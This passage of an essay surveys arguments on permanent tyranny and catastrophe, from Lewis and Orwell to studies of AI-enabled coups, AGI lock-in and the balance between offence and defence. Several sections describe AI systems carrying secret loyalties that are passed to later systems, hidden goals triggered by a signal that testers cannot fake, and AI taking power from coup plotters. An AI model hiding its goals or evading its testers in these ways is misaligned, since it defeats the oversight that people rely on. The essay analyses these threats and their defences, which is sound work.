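The literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. In one of his examples, a passenger who buys an aeroplane ticket gains no power of his own, because the people who control the aircraft can refuse to carry him, and other people can use aircraft to bomb him.

Lewis thought the living have the same kind of power over people not yet born. Each generation shapes the next, which usually resists and undoes part of the work. He asked what would happen if one generation learned to shape its descendants completely, through selective breeding, conditioning before birth and a perfected psychology. Later generations might have better machines, but that generation would already have decided what they did with them. Only a minority of that generation would do the shaping, so the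 result would be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

He called this minority the Conditioners. He noted that earlier schemes for moulding children had mostly failed because real mothers and children were too stubborn, but he expected a powerful state with scientific methods to succeed. He also thought the Conditioners would have no morality to guide them. They would know how to produce any conscience they liked in other people, so they would see their own as just another product and act on impulse.

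That last step is doubtful. Knowing how to change other people's beliefs does not make anyone give up their own, and a sincere believer might use this power to spread their beliefs. But the argument about permanence does not depend on that step, since people designed to approve of a regime would not want to overthrow it. MacAskill similarly argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a future dictator who could choose the preferences of new people and new AI systems would not even need to spy on them. Lewis does not explain how the Conditioners would stay united or find successors who agreed with them.

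George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), proposed that despotism tends to follow when the most important weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought muskets had helped the American and French revolutions succeed because people could make them almost anywhere. Because only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, he thought that two or three huge states might divide the world, avoid using the bomb on each other, and hold everyone else down in an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

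Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that is easy to make, which is the danger Orwell thought the world had escaped. Orwell wrote that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have brought back barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state. A small group that wants to rule gains more from expensive weapons than from cheap ones, which help small groups that want to destroy.

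His forecast was partly right. The great powers did settle into what he called a "cold war", and they have not used nuclear weapons against each other. But many more countries became democracies over the next fifty years, and one of the huge states, the Soviet Union, broke up in 1991 while it still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads. That August, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused or stalled, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had far better weapons than the crowd outside the parliament, but they needed soldiers willing to use them.

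### Why rulers need other people

Rulers also depend on officials and on millions of workers. Even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow him if they become dissatisfied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues on this point.

Suppose a coup needs all of 20 commanders to obey the plotters, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. Real commanders, though, watch each other, so a few early refusals can make the rest refuse. They may also give in if they see the plotters succeeding early on, which is why a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country.

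### Coups without supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country without winning anyone over. They mean AI far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They describe three factors that would make a coup more likely once such AI existed.

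Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A head of state might insist that, as commander-in-chief, he should have robots that obey his orders. If a rival country were arming quickly, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had decided what they should do if he gave an illegal order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen without any plan for a coup, because leaders have legitimate authority and it is hard to specify in advance when a machine should disobey them.

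A small group could also take control through AI systems that are secretly loyal to it. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI systems to build a next generation that appeared to serve its users but really served him. That generation could pass the hidden loyalty on to later ones, some of which an army might eventually buy. Researchers have already trained AI models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. So far such deception is basic and easy to discover, and training it into a prominent system without colleagues noticing would be very difficult. It would be easier if AI systems did most of the work of developing AI, because few people would be in a position to notice.

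The third is that a few people might have sole use of the most powerful AI. Training the best models is getting more expensive, so fewer organisations can afford to compete, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. A project's executives might keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Whoever controlled them could have more work done on weapons and strategy than the whole world does today.

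These dangers reinforce each other. In one scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The army then deploys drones and tanks with this hidden loyalty, and he uses them to surround the White House.

If an army already relied on autonomous weapons, a group could take control of them in several ways:

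- The weapons might be designed to obey one leader above the law.
- They might contain a secret loyalty to someone outside the army.
- A group with much better AI than anyone else might hack into them.

A group could also secretly build its own robot army, even if the state had not automated its forces. Or it could use AI to plan an old-fashioned coup, or to help an elected leader dismantle a democracy step by step.

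In Romania, Ceaușescu fell when the army changed sides. A ruler whose soldiers were machines that obeyed him would not face that danger. Strikes would achieve little if AI systems and robots could do the strikers' work, and he could even replace the allies who had helped him to power.

Machines could make coups easier or harder. If copies of a single AI system replaced the 20 commanders and all made the same decision, a 90 per cent chance that one copy obeyed would be a 90 per cent chance that they all did. But if the system reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse, and the plotters could not get round this by finding more willing officers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. They also want armies to buy their AI from several suppliers, and governments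 to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected on the online forum LessWrong that anyone who tried such a coup would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup, and they couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that after a successful coup, AI systems that had hidden their real aims might take over from the plotters. That is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but everyone else would remain without power whether the plotters or the AI ended up in control.

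### What permanent control would require

A coup gives its leaders control of one country, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that if AI developed very quickly, the leading country might become so dominant that whoever seized it could go on to control the world. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a dominant institution, meaning a body that has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it, could probably last for millions of years. Its main case is an institution that most of the world's powers agree to set up, so the paper is evidence about how long control could last, not about whether a small group could get it.

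They assume that AGI exists and that people could solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They think solving a fairly easy version would be enough. The institution would need AI only about as capable as people, and it could ban any rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive to check. Those systems' values would also only need to be close to what the founders wanted. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, and its rule could also be permanent. They are asking whether such an institution is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody might want one that its own founders could never change.

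Present AI does not meet either assumption. AGI would have to match people at physical as well as mental work, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that building robots that can do the physical work would take significant technological progress. It would also have to be aligned, but MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the same year that there was no widely accepted way to align and control advanced AI, and that leading experts therefore saw a substantial risk of AI taking over.

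### Storing a ruler's wishes

Rulers have never been able to tell their successors what to do in every situation. The Bible has influenced people for some two thousand years, but nobody can ask its writers about cloning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing values in minds that later officials could consult. These might be whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, or AIs that had discussed difficult cases with the founders until they could predict the founders' answers to new ones. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

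MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and giving every post in the Politburo, the police and the army to a copy. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if there had been no interference from abroad. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of one person might come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. Stalin's copies might have distrusted each other as much as he distrusted his colleagues. This is one reason the three researchers expect newly designed AI to serve a regime better than copies of its leader would.

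A computer would store such a mind as a very long string of binary digits, each 0 or 1, and faults in the hardware might change some of them. Error correction protects against this by storing information redundantly. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each digit and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a chance *p* of being wrong by the end of a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

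3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>

If *p* is 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. The table shows what happens with more copies, if someone compares them at the end of each year and corrects any that disagree with the majority.

| Copies of one digit | Chance that the majority is wrong in a year | Chance that this happens within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
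| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 0.0035% |

Each extra pair of copies makes an error nearly 300 times less likely. With fifteen copies, a trillion digits would have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years without an error. More efficient codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes while adding only a fixed proportion of extra storage.

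Calculations can use the same method. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common answer becomes the starting point for the next one. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain, the number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would roughly double it.

These results hold only if the errors are independent. Suppose a flaw in the program that compares the copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of changing all of them in the same way. That is more than thirty times the risk that remains with three copies, and adding more copies would not reduce it. A fire or a meteorite can also destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to keep them in many places.

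### Goals that change through learning

Error correction can ensure that a computer stores and follows its instructions accurately, but not that an AI system which learns about the world will keep the same goals, because learning can change them without any hardware fault. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this objection themselves. An AI whose task was to protect a religion would have to decide whether each new sect belonged to it, and after centuries of such decisions its idea of the religion might have changed.

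Majority voting helps if the changes are random, so that one copy drifts while the others do not, but it is useless if every copy drifts the same way. If studying history makes all of them doubt the founders' creed, a vote among ten thousand copies will go against the creed.

The three authors suggest several other safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. When an important question came up, it could start fresh copies of the original mind and explain the situation to each in a different way. Different conclusions would warn the institution that the explanations had swayed the copies. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. The institution could also test all of them in simulated crises and examine their internal workings.

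An AI system with hidden aims might pass the tests by waiting for a signal the testers could not fake. For example, it could behave perfectly until someone showed it the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The testers could not find those factors, but the system could check them instantly. To catch it, the testers would have to understand how the system worked inside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is more likely than not to become possible for an institution willing to pay for it.

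As a last resort, the institution could forbid any line of thought that caused trouble, or stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Complete stagnation would remove most of the need to learn. It would also be dangerous in the very long run, because a society that stopped inventing things too early could not leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

Hanson doubts that living for ever would give anyone stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values greatly. Software is immortal too, he writes, yet "it consistently rots". The comparison with firms is imperfect, because firms change partly by replacing their staff, whereas a regime could keep resetting its AI to its original state. But software often stops working properly even when nobody has altered it, because the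 machines and programs around it have changed. The regime's AI would have the same problem unless the regime could also stop the world from changing. Stopping change might be possible for a stagnant society on one planet, but it would be much harder for one that kept inventing things.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about complete stability than about storing information and resisting opponents. They know of no convincing objection to it, but admit they have not ruled out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate without serious harm.

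### Disasters and opponents

An institution that kept everything it needed in each of many places could survive any local disaster, but a global one is more serious. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that a natural disaster will destroy humanity's potential this century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of lasting a million years is 37 per cent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AI civilisation would be much safer, partly because diseases would not infect it. The main global danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight for years, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. If its risk were a hundredth of Ord's figure, it would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

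Human opponents could not weaken the institution by refusing to work, since AI would do every necessary job. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for that. To show that this is possible in principle, the three authors imagine one loyal AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching one person for a year would have cost about $88,000, and watching all eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion, around seven times world output. There were also only enough chips to watch a few million people at most. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and after a hundredfold fall, watching everyone would cost about 7 per cent of 2022 world output.

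The institution could probably manage with much less. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space that it did not control. Any government that wanted to protect civilisation from Bostrom's easy bomb might need to stop people from building such weapons anyway.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider computer security the most worrying weak point. They accept that an attack might cause failures everywhere in a highly centralised world, when a less centralised one would have survived. Keeping identical copies increases this risk because they all share the same flaws. A thousand data centres on different continents protect well against earthquakes, but they may give little protection against someone who can break into their shared software. The institution could use different designs in different places, but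 that would make it harder to check that they all had the same goals.

This weakness also bears on the question of why small groups that can destroy everything else could not destroy a tyranny. They might be able to if they had AI as good as the ruler's. A regime would have to keep such AI from them for as long as it ruled, so the argument depends heavily on the regime's dominance being uncontested.

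### What ended earlier regimes

No government has lasted close to a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four causes that have brought down or transformed past regimes and argue that technology could remove each of them.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a regime's survival. Hitler spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted only twelve years before it was defeated in a world war. Foreigners can also undermine a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because there would be no foreign countries, but someone would first have to create it.

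Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems would not age. But the philosopher Anders Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's time in power, in an analysis that was unpublished when the three authors cited it. His estimate suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways before old age can remove them.

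By this estimate, immortality would do little by itself, but ageing could still matter once a regime had dealt with its other problems. As an invented example, suppose a dictator has a 10 per cent chance each year of falling to his enemies and a 3 per cent chance of dying. He lasts about eight years on average. If he stops ageing and cannot die in any other way, the average rises only to ten years. If he defeats all his enemies but still ages, it rises to about 33 years, and if he removes both risks, he never loses power.

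New technology has changed what societies value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would stop if people invented everything that could be invented, though nobody knows whether or when that might happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could be secure before then, because a new invention would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overtake it. This seems less certain if the invention is a new way to break into computers.

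The remaining cause is rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and replacing them with loyal AI would prevent this. Others succeed against forces that stay loyal, and a large enough advantage in weapons and numbers would prevent those. Orwell's rule is more convincing here than it was in 1945, because the expensive weapons would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to use them.

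Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), gives a similar list. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it might fix some features of society for billions of years. He admits that this claim about permanence was one of the weakest parts of his case and that he treated it in a "pretty hand-wavy" way, and he is still far from confident about it. He thinks technology could greatly reduce ageing, natural disasters and rulers' ignorance of what their subjects are doing. It might not reduce competition between societies in the same way, because advanced societies could still attack each other. A ruler with complete control at home might have to keep changing society to keep up with rivals.

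Karnofsky suggests three ways this competition might end. The first society to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead over the others within months. The great powers might divide up space and find a way to enforce the agreement. Or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack, leaving each ruler secure in his own territory. Hanson is sceptical about the sudden lead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to explaining how one power could take over the world. This is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and Hanson thinks it is unlikely.

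His objection is stronger against a small group that starts with one company or one country than against a world government formed by agreement. Such a group can succeed only if it gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* are of no use to it until then.

Even a ruler of the whole Earth might eventually meet rivals from elsewhere. Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and concludes that no one could rule for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also treat aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable institution. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered, and would put the chance at 20 per cent at the very least. They expect the first meeting with aliens to be billions of years away, so aliens would be very unlikely to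 end a tyranny within its first few million years.

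## Whether good actors can offset bad ones

Good people can offset harm by preventing it, repairing it or outweighing it. A town might prevent a fire by inspecting old wiring, rebuild the houses after a fire, or open a hospital that saves more lives than the fire took.

Good actors can repair harm only if something is left to restore and somebody is free to restore it. To outweigh harm, they need a future in which people can go on doing good. If humanity dies out, nobody can do either. Under a permanent tyranny, people could still make life more bearable by being kind to each other, but this would not give them back any control over civilisation's course. Only prevention helps against a loss that nobody can repair, so anyone who expects good people to win in such a case has to explain how those people would prevent it.

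### Numbers, motives and knowledge

On 26 September 2001, fifteen days after the attack on the World Trade Center, The New York Times published Gould's article about it, *A Time of Gifts*. He repeated his earlier figure of 10,000 kindnesses for every act of cruelty, and added that good and kind people outnumber all others "by thousands to one". His wife and stepdaughter had set up a depot to supply the rescue workers with things like face masks and shoe inserts. One evening a cook gave the family a dozen apple puddings to deliver. Gould thought so few would mean nothing among thousands of workers, until an exhausted firefighter told him that the pudding was the loveliest thing he had seen in four days.

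Gould was probably right about how most people behave, but the kindness he described as outweighing harm did not bring back any of the nearly 3,000 people whom 19 hijackers had killed. His ratio of good people to others, if it is 5,000 to one, still leaves about 1.6 million others in a world of more than eight billion. Few of them would ever try to kill on a large scale, but those few could be enough to form a small group.

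Outnumbering bad actors can also help prevent harm. Passengers on the fourth plane hijacked on 11 September 2001 learned by telephone that other planes had been flown into buildings, and they fought back. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field, killing everyone on board, before it could reach its target, probably the Capitol or the White House. The people on the first three planes also outnumbered the hijackers, but they had little reason to think that the hijackers meant to crash, so their majority didn't help them.

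In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Even the worst atrocities, he argues, were mostly a means to something else or a side effect. From this he concludes that the best possible future, which he calls "eutopia", is much more likely than the worst, "anti-eutopia".

Persson and Savulescu accept the claim about motives but not the optimism. They point out that even if the best future is more likely than the worst, a moderately bad one might be more likely than either. Governments might fight a nuclear war for power or wealth without wanting anyone's death for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu expect terrible mistakes partly because people think wishfully about their own plans and underestimate the danger to others. They add that anger can grow into rage while gratitude has no equally intense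 form, so people who are harmed may take excessive revenge.

Persson and Savulescu's reply is a good answer to MacAskill's argument, but it has a more hopeful side that they don't discuss. Harm that nobody wants is easier to prevent than harm that somebody wants. Chemical companies could accept a substitute for CFCs because they did not want a hole in the ozone layer, whereas someone who wants everybody dead would not accept a substitute. The reply implies that many more people might cause a disaster, but most of these additional people would stop if someone showed them the danger and offered them another way to get what they wanted.

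People who would destroy a civilisation may think they are doing good, so the rarity of people who do evil for its own sake does little to weaken the argument about small groups. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders taught that killing people could benefit their souls. Nielsen (2025) notes in *ASI existential risk* that some people who try to bring about an apocalypse expect to be among a few survivors who will build a better world.

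The physicist David Deutsch's case that good actors can offset bad ones rests mainly on knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people suffer evils because they do not yet know how to prevent them, and that people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Open societies welcome criticism, so they should discover their mistakes sooner than enemies who punish it. In 1933, for example, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from universities. One of them, Hans Bethe, later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. A sect that punishes doubt is also likely to struggle to find out why an experiment has failed.

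But attackers don't have to learn faster than everyone else, because they can copy. In 1938, German chemists discovered sarin, the nerve gas that Aum later used in Tokyo. An open society may publish most of what an attacker needs to know before anyone has worked out a defence.

Lessons from one disaster can also help cause another. After September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers could not force open. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind one of these doors and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. This is the kind of error correction Deutsch has in mind, but it took two disasters. Deutsch says the harm from an innovation is always limited unless the innovation ends the growth of knowledge itself, which is the exception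 that matters here.

Sometimes people do learn without a disaster. Nielsen describes how researchers were trying to make "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some scientists came to think that immune systems would not recognise such bacteria, which might then spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Many of these researchers helped publish a warning and publicly gave up the work before anyone had made a mirror bacterium. This supports Deutsch better than the cockpit doors example does, although it depended on the researchers agreeing about the danger.

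### When a majority is enough

Whether a good majority can offset a few bad actors depends on how people's actions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual contributions combine to produce a public good, a benefit that everyone in a community shares. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on be each person's contribution, and *X* the amount the community gets.

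- **Sum:** *X* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>. Donations to a food bank work like this.
- **Weakest link:** *X* is the smallest contribution. If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch decides how well the wall protects everyone.
- **Best shot:** *X* is the largest contribution. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the city.

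The economist Hirshleifer expected people to leave less of the work to others in weakest-link cases than in ordinary ones, and more in best-shot cases. If every other family has raised its wall to three metres, a family that stops at two floods itself along with its neighbours, so it has a strong reason to finish. A missile crew, however, can hope that another battery will hit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them.

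Disasters often resemble the weakest-link case, because a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Hirshleifer thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. It may explain some of what Gould saw in New York, although most of the help he described, such as the puddings, was a sum of separate contributions.

This reason for hope assumes that everyone wants to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who wanted to cause one would not care about being harmed by it. Suppose that 999 people each do one unit of good and one person does 100 units of harm.

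| How actions combine | Result for everyone |
|---|---|
| Sum | 899 |
| Weakest link | −100 |
| Best shot | 1 |

When effects add up, the majority easily outweighs the minority. In the weakest-link case, the majority could be a million times larger and the result would still be −100. A weapon that could end civilisation makes defence a weakest-link problem, because one successful attack is enough, however many others fail.

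In the best-shot case, a single capable defender can protect everybody. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. If an asteroid ever threatened the Earth, one country might be able to deflect it for everyone. Unlike an asteroid, though, an attacker can look for a way round the defence.

Many real threats combine these rules. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, and one company's work was enough to protect anyone who installed it. But many organisations had not done so by 12 May, when a program called WannaCry began spreading through the flaw. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program first tried to contact an unregistered web address,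 and he stopped most of the spread by registering it. One person did a great deal of good very quickly, but the program had already done much of its damage. The damage was bearable only because hospitals could rebook patients and restore computers.

### How many attempts defenders would have to stop

Suppose, as before, that there is one attempt a year to end civilisation, and that each would succeed if nobody intervened. If defenders have a probability *q* of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that civilisation survives a century is *q*<sup>100</sup>.

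| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success in a century |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 99.99% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

If there were one attempt a year, defenders would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts to keep the risk of at least one succeeding within a century below 10 per cent. If there were ten attempts a year, or the period were a thousand years, they would have to stop about 99.99 per cent.

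Several imperfect defences can together stop almost all attacks. Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent defences, such as control of dangerous materials, police work and protective equipment. If each stops 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if one attacker in a hundred is an insider who can get past all three, about 1.1 per cent of attempts succeed. With one attempt a year, the risk of at least one success over a century rises from 9.5 to 67 per cent. A fourth defence that the same insider could get past would hardly help.

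Attackers' own mistakes reduce the number of attacks that defenders have to stop. If 99 attempts in 100 would fail through incompetence, as Aum Shinrikyo's attempts with biological weapons apparently did, defenders who stop 90 per cent of the rest let only one attempt in 1,000 succeed. But defenders don't control how competent attackers are, and better technology could remove this protection.

A defence's unbroken record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A defence that stops 98 per cent of attempts has a 36 per cent chance of stopping fifty in a row. Even if it does, it has an 87 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next hundred. People who had seen all fifty attempts fail might reasonably feel safe, and might even decide to spend less on protection.

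In October 1984, an Irish Republican Army (IRA) bomb in a Brighton hotel killed five people but missed the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The IRA then told the government, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." In 1991 it fired mortar shells at Downing Street while Thatcher's successor, John Major, was meeting his ministers, but killed no one there. The IRA never killed a prime minister, and by the end of the 1990s it had stopped trying, mostly because of a political settlement.

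Defenders do not have to stay lucky for ever if the attempts stop. A settlement could stop the IRA's attempts because the IRA had political aims and leaders who could negotiate. Making peace with every isolated person who might want to destroy civilisation would be much harder. Defenders could instead reduce the number of people who have the means to try, for example by controlling materials, but surveillance strict enough to find every such person would require great power over everyone else.

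### What happens when both sides spend more

Whether defenders can reach these success rates depends partly on whether conditions favour offence or defence. Analysts have often expressed this balance as a ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes the same ratio will hold when both sides double their forces. In their models, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

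One model represents an invasion. For example, suppose a country has ten mountain passes, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers from each side. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many passes as it can and loses two soldiers for every defender it meets.

| Size of each army | Defenders in each pass | Passes attacked | Attackers who get through |
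|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defender can guard the passes only thinly, and the attacker can concentrate on a few of them. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to guard every pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this may partly explain France's defeat in 1940. France had not extended its fortifications, the Maginot Line, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans went round them. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

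Their other model concerns flaws in software. The attacker gains something only by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, and that the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defender finds and repairs *D*. The expected number left for the attacker to use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender hasn't fixed. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25, and if each finds 90, it falls back to 9. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore make computers less safe for a while before making them safer. The two researchers find the same general pattern when they vary their assumptions. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, for instance because they use similar tools.

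Reducing the number of usable flaws helps if each one does limited damage, but it helps much less if the attacker needs only one to succeed. When each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender has only one left to repair, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found it. The defender would then have almost no protection until it repaired that last flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe mostly compare opponents that spend similar amounts, whereas a civilisation can spend far more than a small group. If defenders have repaired 90 of 100 flaws and a small group finds only one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is one the defenders missed. This version of the argument from numbers does concern prevention. But to reduce that chance to one in a thousand, defenders would have to repair 99.9 per cent of the flaws, even against an attacker who finds just one.

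The models also give attackers a limited number of ways in, but defenders cannot guard every route if new ones keep appearing. This is more likely in software and biology than on land, because people keep writing code and making discoveries, while mountain passes rarely change. The software model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automated tools would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could use them to find most flaws faster than programmers created them.

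### The case for favouring defence

If the balance between attack and defence depends on what people invent, they could try to invent more of what helps defence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for this in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called the approach "d/acc", for "defensive acceleration", but the "d" also stands for words such as "decentralised" and "democratic". He wanted engineers to work faster on things like cleaner indoor air, early warning of epidemics, more secure software and better ways for people to judge what is true. He gave Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, as an example of how easy defence can help people govern themselves.

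Defences of this kind have an advantage over policing, because they work without anyone first having to identify the bad actors. They can also work against threats that nobody understands. After the stench of the Thames in the summer of 1858, London built a huge sewer system. Many officials still thought that foul air caused cholera, and Robert Koch did not identify the bacterium until the 1880s. The sewers ended London's cholera epidemics anyway, by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. The last big outbreak, in 1866, was in a part of the East End that the new system did not yet serve. Clean indoor air could similarly protect people from many airborne diseases, whether or not someone had spread them deliberately.

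A move towards defence might not bring steady improvement, though. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, published by the research organisation GovAI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, they do best when defence has a large advantage, because each can deter the other without spending much on arms. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do relatively little damage. States that started in that position and improved their defences might therefore pass through a worse period first. This reasoning doesn't apply to weapons that could end civilisation, since any war fought with them would do great damage.

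Nielsen supports efforts like Buterin's but doubts that they will be enough. He points out that some simple weapons, such as nuclear weapons, are very hard to defend against, and that nothing guarantees a defence for every attack. More than eighty years after the first nuclear weapon, no country has a shield that would reliably stop a large missile attack. Nuclear powers rely instead on deterring each other, and deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die.

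Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, also considers whether people might one day find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy method of mass destruction like Bostrom's imagined bomb. Some recipes would be dangerous only if people discovered them too early. Long-range missiles, for instance, would be much less of a threat to a world that already had an effective missile shield. This supports Buterin's case, since it makes early work on defence more valuable. But Nielsen thinks there might also be "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. If somebody found an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would be to have stopped the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible and worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves, noting that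 something similar happened naturally when life began.

Nobody knows whether a dominant recipe exists. If one does, defensive work cannot make the world safe, though it is still worthwhile against other threats.

Nielsen also discusses the hope that people can deal with problems as they arise, as they did with ozone depletion. He thinks this strategy has had thousands of successes for every failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, and will keep working in the short term. But it depends on dangers developing slowly enough for people to react. Even Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers and a former physics teacher, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

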